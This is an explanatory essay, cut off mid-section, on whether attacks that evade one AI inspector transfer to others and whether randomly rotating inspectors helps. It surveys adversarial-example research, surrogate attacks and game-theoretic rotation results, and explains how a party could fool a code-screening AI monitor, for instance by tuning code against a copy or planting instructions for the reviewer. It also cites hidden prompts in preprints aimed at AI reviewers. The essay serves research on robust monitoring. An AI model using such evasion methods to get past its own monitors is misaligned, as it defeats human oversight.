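# Whether evading one AI inspector means evading them all: transfer of attacks between models and the limits of rotating inspectors

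## Rotating inspectors and the problem of transferable evasion

An AI inspector is a model that examines a party's conduct or data and reports violations of a rule. Spam filters and malware scanners already do this for email and software, and some AI governance proposals would have models inspect AI developers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with an international halt on such research. In one, an AI screens all production and research code at declared organizations. It might output only its findings, for instance that a file implements a new training algorithm, so that human inspectors never see proprietary details. Scher notes that someone must ensure the reviewing AI is good at the job and not vulnerable to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules).

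Suppose such an agreement is in force and the identity of the screening model is public. A laboratory that wants to continue forbidden work can get the same model, or a similar one, and test its code on that copy first. If the copy flags the code, the engineers can rename, restructure or split it up until it passes, then submit that version. The inspector will miss this violation even if it is excellent at screening code that nobody has prepared for it. Cruder versions of this already happen. *Review the Code, Not the Story*, a 2026 proposal for reforming scientific peer review, cites a report of 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with hidden prompts intended to manipulate AI-assisted reviewing.

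A natural remedy is rotation, which means keeping a pool of inspectors and drawing one at random for each inspection, after the laboratory has committed to its code. Researchers call this a moving target defence or a randomized ensemble. The laboratory can still tune its code against any inspector it has a copy of, but it no longer knows which inspector will be drawn. Rotation helps only if code that evades one inspector has a fair chance of being caught by another.

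### Rotation and panels

Rotation assigns each case to one inspector, whereas a panel has several inspectors examine the same case and combine their verdicts. Suppose a doctored case fools two of three inspectors. A panel that decides by majority always passes it, while rotation catches it one time in three. If the case fools only one inspector, the majority panel always catches it, while rotation misses it one time in three. A panel that flags a case whenever any member objects would catch both, but it requires three examinations instead of one and inherits every member's false alarms. A case that fools all three inspectors will get past any arrangement of them.

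Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, trained a pool of image classifiers from different random starting points. They used the same pool to measure how well a single randomly drawn model withstood attacks and how well panels of 10, 20 and 50 models did.

### The vocabulary of evasion

Most of what researchers know about evading models comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. In a standard example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a stop sign makes a model classify it as a yield sign, though a person still sees a stop sign. If f is the model and x the original input, the evader looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x).

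How the evader finds δ depends on its access to the model. An evader with white-box access has the model's internal parameters, so it can compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that most increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. An evader with black-box access lacks the parameters and at most sees the model's answers to inputs it chooses. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also uses "gray-box" for anything in between, such as an evader who knows a model's design but not its parameters.

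An evader without white-box access to the target inspector can use a surrogate, a stand-in model that it holds or trains itself. The laboratory's private copy of the code-screening model is a surrogate. The evader uses white-box methods to make adversarial examples on the surrogate, then tries them on the target. Examples that also fool the target have transferred. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the source model, here the surrogate, that also succeed on a given other model. Many studies report a slightly different figure, the share of all altered inputs that the other model gets wrong, whether or not they fooled the source.

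A universal attack is one fixed change that causes errors on many different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such changes for six image networks. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would, then trims the total back to the permitted size. The resulting pattern is faint, and anyone can add it to any photograph. The pattern built for the network VGG-19 changed that network's answer on 77.8% of images that were not used to build it.

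"Universal" here means that one pattern works across many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested separately whether it also works on other models. The VGG-19 pattern changed the answers of the five other networks on between 53.6% and 73.5% of images, with the highest figure on VGG-16, a closely related network. The GoogLeNet pattern transferred less well, changing answers on 78.9% of images for GoogLeNet itself and 39.2% to 46.2% for the other networks. An inspected party would like a pattern with both properties, so that it could use the same disguise for all of its violations and against all of the inspectors.

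### How researchers found transfer

Evasion is older than deep learning. NIST's history of the subject includes two papers from 2004 in which researchers constructed adversarial examples against the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient methods could produce such examples efficiently. One of the groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that examples made to fool one network often fooled others with different architectures, although nobody had designed them to.

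To test whether attacks transferred only because the networks had learned from the same images, Szegedy and colleagues split a standard collection of handwritten digits into two halves of 30,000 images each. They trained networks on each half, then tested whether digits altered to fool a network trained on one half also fooled a network trained on the other. With the smallest changes that fooled the source network, the other network erred on 5% to 8% of the digits. When the researchers amplified the changes, the figure rose to between 22% and 50%. Random noise caused errors on only 2% to 3%. Attacks therefore transferred even between networks with no training images in common, though only modestly at the smallest distortions. Because transfer depends heavily on how far an evader may alter its input, Zhou and colleagues later argued that nobody should assume it automatically.

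A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), confirmed the effect and added that models which misclassify the same altered input often agree on the wrong answer. (Why separately trained models should share mistakes is the matter of the next section.)

Transfer between models went from a curiosity to a security problem in 2016, when Papernot, Jha and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier that they could reach only over the internet. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically for its customers. The resulting service labelled 94.97% of digits correctly and revealed nothing about its internal workings. Acting as the evader, they then drew 100 new digits on a laptop trackpad and asked the service to label them. They trained a surrogate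 model on those labels, shifted each digit slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's answer, and had the service label the new digits too. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 digits after six rounds.

The surrogate read only 67% of digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits made with it, and 84.24% when the researchers started from 150 digits from the standard test set instead. Both figures include the roughly one in twenty digits that the service would have misread anyway. Each pixel could change by as much as 30% of its range, though people could still read the digits. In a parallel test on traffic signs, attacks made with a surrogate that was 60.12% accurate transferred as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates that were 71.42% accurate. Evidently, an evader can use an inaccurate copy of the inspector as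 long as its boundary between "pass" and "flag" runs in roughly the same place.

Across the nine surrogate architectures that Papernot and colleagues tested, the transfer rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. They concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect, but this understates the difference, which is large enough to matter to somebody choosing a pool of inspectors.

In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested how well attacks transfer within and between five methods of classifying digits, including deep neural networks, logistic regression (a simple linear method) and decision trees (which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests). They first trained five models per method, each on different data. Attacks transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94%, and between deep networks at rates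 of 49% or more.

They then tested each method on digits altered to fool the others. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression. The deep network did much better, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of altered digits depending on which method the attack targeted. This range is partly hard to interpret because the changes made against decision trees were about a tenth the size of the others. Although the five methods were quite different, their errors were not independent. When the researchers combined all five and took the most frequent answer, the combination still misclassified 44.14% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression. The same team also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, causing error rates of 96.19% and 88.94% with only 800 queries to each.

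All of these models are small by present standards, but the basic pattern persists on larger ones, though it varies widely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests more than a hundred attack methods under common conditions, mostly with one network, ResNet-50, as the surrogate. A basic repeated-gradient attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, a second network of broadly similar design on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, on 7.5%. A later method, GRA, fooled the same three on 97.5%, 84.6% and 46.3% of images, so rotating among them would give much less protection than the first attack's results suggest. A low transfer rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the pair of models, and a better attack can raise it.

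### Four levels of evader knowledge

Results on rotation are hard to compare unless one knows what the evader knew. Four levels cover most of the studies.

At level 1 the evader knows which inspector the draw has picked and has full access to it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines a white-box adversary that also has the training data and even the random numbers used in training. Rotation is useless at this level. If the draw leaks before the evader commits itself, the evader has only one known inspector to beat.

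At level 2 the evader has full access to every inspector in the pool but does not know which one will be drawn. It can look for one version of its conduct that fools as many of them as possible. This is the fairest test of rotation itself, because only the draw is secret. It may also be realistic for an agreement between rivals, who could well refuse inspection by a model they have not examined. Zhou and colleagues study a weaker evader, one with access to a single model in the pool, when the draw will probably select another. Their scheme depends on keeping some of the models secret, and it belongs between levels 2 and 3.

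At level 3 the evader knows only the pool's architectures, training procedure and general kind of training data. It trains surrogates in the same way, but attacks that work on them may not work on the pool. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says that an attacker in this position relies somewhat on luck.

At level 4 the evader can only submit cases and see verdicts, as in the MetaMind attack. It can train a surrogate to imitate those verdicts, and more effort helps here, according to the same overview, because attacks transfer better as the imitation improves. The evader lacks the recipe it has at level 3 but gains feedback, so level 4 is not simply a weaker version of level 3. (Tramèr and colleagues give their querying adversary both the recipe and feedback.) Much depends on how many queries the evader can make without being noticed. Eight hundred test cases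 would not stand out at a commercial web service, but a declared laboratory that submitted 800 strange variants of one file to a treaty inspector would attract attention. But if the inspector is a product on general sale, the laboratory can test against it in private.

### Small changes and real conduct

Most of the evidence on transfer concerns small changes to inputs, above all images. An image classifier can give many wrong answers, and attacks that aim for a particular one transfer far less often than attacks that accept any. An inspector typically has only two verdicts, but this difference doesn't matter much. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two classes.

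The restriction to small changes is a bigger problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues judged the security case for that rule to be much weaker than the case for other possible rules. Real evaders don't seem to keep to small changes. In a study described by NIST, researchers looked through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred the images instead of computing optimal changes.

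An inspected laboratory has even more freedom. It can reorganize a project, describe it as something else, plant instructions for the AI reviewer, or move the work to a machine that no inspector sees. Moving the work defeats every inspector in the pool, even if the models share no weakness, because the evidence is missing, so rotation doesn't help. In another respect, the laboratory has less freedom than someone attacking an image classifier, because its code must still run after it is disguised. NIST notes the same constraint in network security, where attack methods adapted from images often produce traffic or programs that could not exist.

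Figures from altered photographs may therefore overstate or understate how often conduct disguised to evade one inspector also evades others. Later sections describe experiments of both kinds and state what the evader could change in each.

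## Theory: why separately trained models share weaknesses

Two networks often fail on the same inputs even when they start from different random numbers, follow different designs and learn from different images. The cause matters to anyone assembling a pool of inspectors. If shared weaknesses come from the training data, inspectors from several companies may fail together because they were trained on the same public code, even if their designs differ. Changing the design might help more if the weaknesses come from the way a network stores what it has learned. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations. Most of the tests use small images, and a few use Android malware.

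### Shared directions

A change to an image can be pictured as a step in a space with one dimension per pixel. The network's decision boundary is the surface in that space where its answer switches. The inputs that fool one network are more likely to overlap with those that fool another if they fill large regions of the space than if they lie in tiny isolated pockets. If they lay in such pockets, a surrogate would be of little use to an evader, because another network's pockets would probably be elsewhere.

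In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how large these regions are. For each input, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular steps as possible that each fool the network. A step succeeds if it makes enough progress along the gradient, even if it doesn't follow the gradient exactly. If a fraction α of the greatest possible progress is enough, up to 1/α² perpendicular steps can succeed (rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels). For example, if a fifth is enough, up to 25 steps can succeed.

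Between two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 perpendicular steps fooled the source network, and 24.87 of those also fooled the target. A random mixture of these steps fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, shared much less, with averages of 15.18 and 2.24, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. For Android malware, a step meant switching up to ten of the 1,000 yes-or-no properties used to describe an app to the model. On average, 42 separate changes fooled the source, and 22 of those also fooled the target. An evader needs only one change that works, so even an average of 2.24 is enough, and a larger number lets it reject changes that would look odd or break its program.

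The overlap makes sense because the boundaries of different models lie close together. In one comparison of digit networks, an image had to move 1.64 units on average to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. An evader who moves an image slightly further than needed to cross the first boundary therefore crosses both. Adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels) widened the gap to 0.63 units, which was still too small to matter because the attacks could move an image by 5 units.

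These distances also explain why small attacks transfer poorly. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate may not reach another model's boundary. Zhou and colleagues, who doubt that transfer is automatic, expect boundaries to differ more when training from different random starts leaves the networks with widely scattered weights (their internal parameters). They propose measuring that scatter. But scatter is weak evidence that boundaries differ, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of weights a great deal without changing the network's answers.

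An evader can sometimes work without a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted each digit along the line between them, away from its own class. The shift reduced the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, that of a deep network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. For this attack, the evader needs only enough examples of both classes, which for an inspected laboratory would be code that passes and code that gets flagged.

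Attacks do not always transfer, however. The same team trained a linear model and a quadratic model (which can also multiply pixel values together) to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between the two at a rate above 60%. They then marked two central pixels in each image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The linear model could not use this mark, because neither pixel alone distinguishes the digits, but the quadratic model could use it to tell them apart perfectly. Ordinary attacks still fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the marked pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. Fooling both required combining the two changes, so a pool like this would stop an evader who has a copy of only one inspector, but not one who has copies of both.

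### Useful patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that separately trained models share weaknesses because the training data contain faint patterns that do predict the right answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an evader has made the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust if the evader can reverse the agreement. Ears and tails are robust features of animals, while a texture too faint for people to notice may be useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks use both kinds.

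A code-screening inspector might have a similar weakness if it relied on the names that engineers usually give to training routines. These names are good evidence of what the code does, but anyone can change them.

To show that non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
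2. For each training photograph they picked a new class, and altered the photograph very slightly until the network put it in that class. A dog might now count as a cat for the network, though a person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the new class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled from beginning to end.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

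When the researchers picked the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The network had learned something from images of dogs labelled "cat" that also holds for real cats, and almost the only thing connecting those images with their labels was the faint alteration.

The alterations might have added some of a cat's visible appearance. Gabriel Goh, another researcher, measured this leakage and found that it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. In a harder version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave every class the label of the next one, so that all cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned from visible content would then call ordinary cats deer. The new network gave the next class's label on only 16.2% of test photographs and the correct label on 43.7%.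 When they made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on faint patterns, the result reversed, with the next class's label on 65.5% of photographs and the correct label on 5.8%.

If the faint patterns belong to the data, networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data will each learn them. An alteration that adds the pattern for "cat" will then mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the harder set, which they had made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that did better on ordinary photographs. Five architectures are not many, and some may simply be better at learning faint patterns of every sort. But the theory predicts this result, and it would explain why different models are weak in overlapping directions.

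The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that deliberately do not transfer, and found that training on them does not produce a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than features of the data. Rotation should work well against these, because the other inspectors have different weights. But an evader who knows about the rotation would look for shared features instead.

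Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. That objection matters less for rotation, since inspectors that do the same task can share a weakness even if the features behind it are useful only for that task. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than accidents of how the images were collected. This hypothesis matters more for rotation, because whiskers will turn up in any collection of cat photographs.

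### Gradients that point the same way

Whatever the cause of transfer, its strength depends on measurable properties of the two models. A model's loss is the number that training pushes down, and it is high when the model gives the correct answer little weight. If ∇ℓ stands for the gradient of the loss, the cosine similarity between the gradients of a surrogate F and an inspector G is

cos θ = (∇ℓ_F · ∇ℓ_G) / (|∇ℓ_F| |∇ℓ_G|),

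where θ is the angle between them. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) calculated that moving an input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the inspector's loss by roughly ε·|∇ℓ_G|·cos θ, where ∇ℓ_G is the inspector's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the inspector is and on how well the gradients align. They also considered how much the surrogate's loss would change if someone retrained it on a fresh sample of data. If it would change a lot, an attack on that surrogate is likely to exploit peculiarities that no other model has.

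They tested these factors on handwritten 8s and 9s, using 5,900 images for the target and 5,900 different ones for the surrogate. They also tested them on Android malware, where the evader could only add properties to an app so that it would still run. Attacks tended to transfer better when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. Simple, strongly regularized surrogates generally produced the attacks that transferred best, which fits the earlier finding that an evader can succeed with an inaccurate surrogate. Within each type of model, simpler targets were harder to fool.

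The exception was random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradients. On digits, small attacks built on other models easily fooled them. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On malware, the forests were much harder to fool because the evader could change only a few properties, and those changes seldom affected every tree. The same type of inspector can therefore be weak or strong in a pool, depending on what the evader can change.

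The instability of surrogates also helps explain an odd result in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. A single-step attack fools the surrogate only about half as often as the basic repeated-gradient attack, yet it fools the network VGG-16 more often, on 54.6% of images. The repeated attack is apparently fitted too closely to the surrogate. Attackers can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many slightly different versions of the image. This raised one attack's success rate against a vision transformer from 14.5% to 31.9%.

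The formula of Demontis and colleagues treats the loss as a straight line, which works for small steps or gently curved models. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, allowed for curvature and proved limits on transfer in both directions. They call a model β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, so a small β means a smoother model. For an attack that aims at one particular wrong answer, such as "pass", the lower bound has the form

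P(transfer) ≥ C − k·√(1 − S_min),

where S_min is the lowest cosine similarity of the two gradients over all inputs. C and k are constants that depend on the models' ordinary error rates, their smoothness and how reliably the attack fools the surrogate. If C is high and the gradients point nearly the same way everywhere, most attacks have to transfer. The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²].

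ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, B is a limit on the size of their gradients, and S_max is the highest cosine similarity over all inputs. ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the evader's chosen answer on an unaltered input. The upper bound holds only while ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive. Greater similarity or a larger β raises the upper bound.

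The square root in the upper bound comes from geometry. If two gradients are an angle θ apart, any step the evader takes is at least θ/2 away from one of them. Its progress against that model is then at most cos(θ/2) of the maximum, which equals √((1 + cos θ)/2). If the gradients are perpendicular, an evader that knows both models can step midway between them and make 71% of full progress against each. If it knows only one model and follows that model's gradient, it makes no progress against the other, to a first approximation. Dissimilar gradients therefore protect much better against an evader with one surrogate than against one that knows every model in the pool. Even with ten models whose gradients are all perpendicular to each other, an evader that knows them all could make 32% of full progress against each.

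Low similarity is not enough, because a gradient describes a model only at one point. Two models' boundaries could zigzag through the same narrow strip, with each segment of one perpendicular to the nearby segment of the other. The models' gradients would be dissimilar almost everywhere, but any step across the strip would cross both boundaries. This cannot happen if the models are smooth, because their gradients cannot turn that sharply.

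Yang and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. In one strong test, a group of models trained only to have dissimilar gradients classified 0.0% of attacked digits correctly, while a group trained for both dissimilarity and smoothness classified 93.0% correctly. Not all of this gain comes from reduced transfer, since smoothing also makes each model harder to fool directly. The bounds are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a transfer rate, because they depend on the most extreme similarity over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure for a large network.

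### Features packed into too little space

A more recent explanation is superposition, the overlap between the directions a network uses to represent different features. Each layer describes its input with a fixed number of values, or dimensions. If the network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, it cannot give every feature its own perpendicular direction. The image network ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 classes using a layer of 512 dimensions. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once. But an evader can slightly activate many unrelated features, so that their overlaps add up to a strong false signal.

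Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress this information into a narrow layer. The researchers knew the direction that represented each class, so they could calculate the best attack in advance. This attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the wrong class's direction and the right one's. An ordinary gradient search found nearly identical attacks. Their cosine similarity to the calculated attacks was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random changes.

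Networks trained on similar data pack their features in similar ways, because the arrangement depends on which features tend to occur together in the data. As the arrangements of different networks became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. This is unusually direct evidence about the cause of transfer, though it comes from tiny networks on an invented task. The team also found attacks with the predicted structure in vision transformers that had an added narrow layer and were trained on real photographs. They think superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability, and that it complements explanations based on the data.

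Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent up to 100 features with 20 hidden units. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them in and became easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. The evidence for ResNet-18 was only indirect. A tool that separates a network's activity into individual features worked better on adversarially trained versions, which suggests that they had less superposition. These experiments measured how vulnerable each network was, not whether attacks transferred between networks.

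Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled photographs. On their reading, the faint alterations contain jumbled combinations of features that are useful in themselves, which is why a new network can learn from them. Both explanations may well be right, with the data determining which features a network learns and the packing determining how an evader can set them off. (Both concern changes to the input; attacks made directly on a model's internal representations are a separate matter, which the section on language models takes up.)

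### Models trained on different data

All of these explanations predict that attacks will still transfer if developers diversify a pool only by training each inspector on a separate sample of the same material, because the useful patterns and their correlations stay the same. Attacks did transfer to some extent between networks trained on separate halves of a digit collection, as the previous section described. In the tests by Demontis and colleagues, surrogates and targets never shared training images, and many of the simpler surrogates did about as well with only a fifth of the data, or 1,180 images. A laboratory would therefore not need the inspector's own training set to build a useful surrogate.

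The theories differ in what they predict for inspectors trained on different data. If non-robust features are accidents of how the data was collected, inspectors trained on independently collected data should share few of them, but features that are parts of real objects, like whiskers, will persist. According to the superposition account, transfer depends on which features occur together. Two datasets could contain the same objects in different combinations, and networks trained on them would pack the features differently, so attacks should transfer less. The gradient bounds make no prediction about data, but they give a reason to measure how similar the candidate inspectors' gradients are on sample cases. Anyone with full access to the inspectors can do this without running an attack, though low similarity would be reassuring only for smooth models.

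An experiment could help separate the explanations by testing attacks between two networks that learned the same features from the same data but packed them differently. If superposition is the main cause of transfer, most attacks should fail to transfer, whereas if shared features are enough, they should still transfer. Gorton and Lewis had no method for controlling superposition in a realistic network, and the narrow layers that Stevinson and colleagues inserted control how much packing occurs but not its exact arrangement.

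A more drastic option is to give inspectors different kinds of evidence, such as the code to one and records of electricity use to another. Tramèr and colleagues considered this as a thought experiment, with two models that each receive a separate part of the input. An attack made only for one model would not transfer to the other, because it would change nothing in the other's input. But they expected that attacks made on a surrogate trained on the whole input would still fool both. To fool both inspectors this way, the laboratory would have to disguise its code and its electricity use together, which may be much harder than altering two groups of pixels because the forbidden work still has to run.

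## Theory: how much random rotation can gain

Rotation is a game with three steps. First, the defender sets the probability of drawing each inspector. The evader, who knows these probabilities and has full access to every inspector (level 2 in the earlier list), then chooses its conduct. Finally, the defender draws an inspector. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) uses the term "oblivious adversary" for this kind of opponent, who knows the whole procedure except the outcome of the random draw.

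Rotating inspectors at random has no advantage when nobody has adapted the conduct they inspect to evade them. Rotation's error rate is the average of the inspectors' error rates, so always using the best inspector would do at least as well. Rotation can beat every inspector used alone only when an evader adapts to the inspectors, and the size of the gain depends on how often one version of the evader's conduct fools several of them at once.

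### A coin toss between two classifiers

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work by hand. In inspection terms, cases lie on a line. Half are harmless and sit at 0, and the other half are violations, split evenly between −1 and +1. One classifier flags everything left of −½, and the other flags everything right of +½. The evader can move any case by up to 1 and wins whenever the classifier errs, including by flagging a harmless case.

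The evader always succeeds against either classifier alone, so the adversarial risk is 1. It moves violations to 0, where neither classifier flags anything, and moves harmless cases into the region that the classifier flags. If the defender picks one of the two classifiers by coin toss, violations at 0 still escape. But a harmless case can be in only one flagged region at a time, so the evader gets it flagged only half the time. The risk falls to ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

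All of this gain comes from the harmless cases. A laboratory that only wants to hide its violations would move them to 0, and the coin toss would not hinder it.

The example also shows why the defender need not keep the odds secret. If the evader always moved harmless cases to the right, the defender could use only the left-hand classifier and cut the risk to ½. The evader can prevent this by tossing a coin to choose left or right, and then neither side can improve its result by changing its odds. Meunier and colleagues proved that such a balance always exists, at least approximately. The lowest risk the defender can achieve is the same whether it commits to its odds before or after the evader chooses. A treaty body could therefore publish the odds of drawing each inspector without increasing its risk, as long as it keeps each draw secret until the laboratory has committed to its code.

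### The MTDeep game

In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) calculated the best odds for picking each network from a pool of real ones. They trained three networks on 50,000 handwritten digits: one convolutional, one fully connected, and one recurrent, which reads the image piece by piece. They then built a fast gradient sign attack against each network, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and tested every attack on every network with 10,000 other digits. The table gives the percentage of digits that each network misread. The last two rows are weighted averages of the three above them.

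| Network that reads the digit | Attack built on the convolutional network | Attack built on the fully connected network | Attack built on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.37 | 52.46 | 25.35 |
| Fully connected | 63.63 | 98.04 | 61.90 |
| Recurrent | 64.28 | 75.92 | 90.35 |
| Equal drawing | 72.1 | 75.5 | 59.2 |
| Best mix | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

If the defender always uses the same network, the evader uses the attack built on it. The defender's best choice is then the convolutional network, against which the attack succeeds 88.4% of the time. If the defender draws all three networks with equal probability, the evader's best attack is the one built on the fully connected network, which succeeds 75.5% of the time. In the best mix, the defender draws the convolutional network with probability 0.274, the fully connected one with 0.061 and the recurrent one with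 0.665. The attack built on the convolutional network then succeeds at a rate of 0.274 × 88.37 + 0.061 × 63.63 + 0.665 × 64.28 = 70.8%. The other two attacks succeed at the same rate, so the evader gains nothing by switching.

The best mix draws the recurrent network two-thirds of the time, even though the attack on it succeeds 90% of the time, because that attack usually fails when the convolutional network is drawn instead. The fully connected network contributes very little, since the best mix of the other two would have an error rate of 71.3%. Ordinary users lose little accuracy, as the best mix reads 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the convolutional network alone.

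The 70.8% figure makes rotation look better than it is, because the evader in this game is weaker than a real level 2 evader would be. It has only three attacks, each built against a single network. An evader with full access would look for a change that raises the errors of all three networks together, weighted by each network's chance of being chosen. The evader in the game must also use the same attack on every digit. If it could compare the three altered versions of each digit and submit the one most likely to succeed, it would do at least as well and probably better.

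Equal drawing can be worse than always using one network. In a second experiment, Sengupta and colleagues adversarially trained the three networks and gave the evader an additional, stronger attack. It succeeded on 20% of digits against the convolutional network, 10% against the fully connected one and 40% against the recurrent one. Equal drawing therefore gave a success rate of 23.3%, worse than always using the convolutional network. Based on their matrix, a defender who never used the recurrent network and split the draws about 60 to 40 between the convolutional and fully connected ones would lower the rate to about 16%. But they tried the stronger attack on only 20 digits, so each digit changes a result by five percentage points.

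### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues also proposed a single number for how well a pool suits rotation, which they call differential immunity. For each attack, take the highest and lowest error rates, in percent, that it causes across the pool, and compute

(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1).

The pool's differential immunity is the smallest of these values over all the attacks. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is high if every attack that works well on some network works badly on another. For the digit networks, the attack on the convolutional network gives the smallest value, (88.37 − 63.63 + 1) / (88.37 + 1) = 0.29. The three designs are about as different as designs for this task get, yet Sengupta and colleagues found that attacks transferred readily between them.

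Differential immunity is a flawed guide to choosing a pool. Suppose every attack causes errors of 90% on the same four inspectors and 10% on the fifth. The differential immunity is 0.89, but the defender should use the fifth inspector every time, because rotation would increase errors. Rotation helps when different inspectors resist different attacks, and the formula cannot show whether they do because it uses only the gap in error rates within each attack.

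The MTDeep paper by Sengupta and colleagues reports a differential immunity of 0.34 for a pool of six image networks attacked with the universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The best mix raised accuracy under attack to 42%, from about 20% for most of the single networks. These figures are unreliable because the paper's matrix of attack results seems to have its rows and columns swapped. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original results, the pattern built for VGG-19 changed the answers of every other network on at least 53.6% of images, but in the MTDeep matrix it does so on fewer than 46% for four of the five. With the matrix corrected, the VGG-19 pattern would succeed against the mix 64.7% of the time, not the reported 58%. The formula for differential immunity gives 0.40 on the printed matrix and 0.30 on the corrected one, and neither matches the reported 0.34.

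### When two inspectors are better than one

The MTDeep game is limited to a short list of attacks. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) removes this limit and analyzes what rotation can achieve when the evader picks the best permitted change for every case. Its results require no assumptions about how the models work and hold for any closed and bounded set of permitted changes, so they apply beyond faint alterations of images.

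With two inspectors, A and B, there are five kinds of case. The table shows an invented pool in which A's risk is 0.6 and B's is 0.7.

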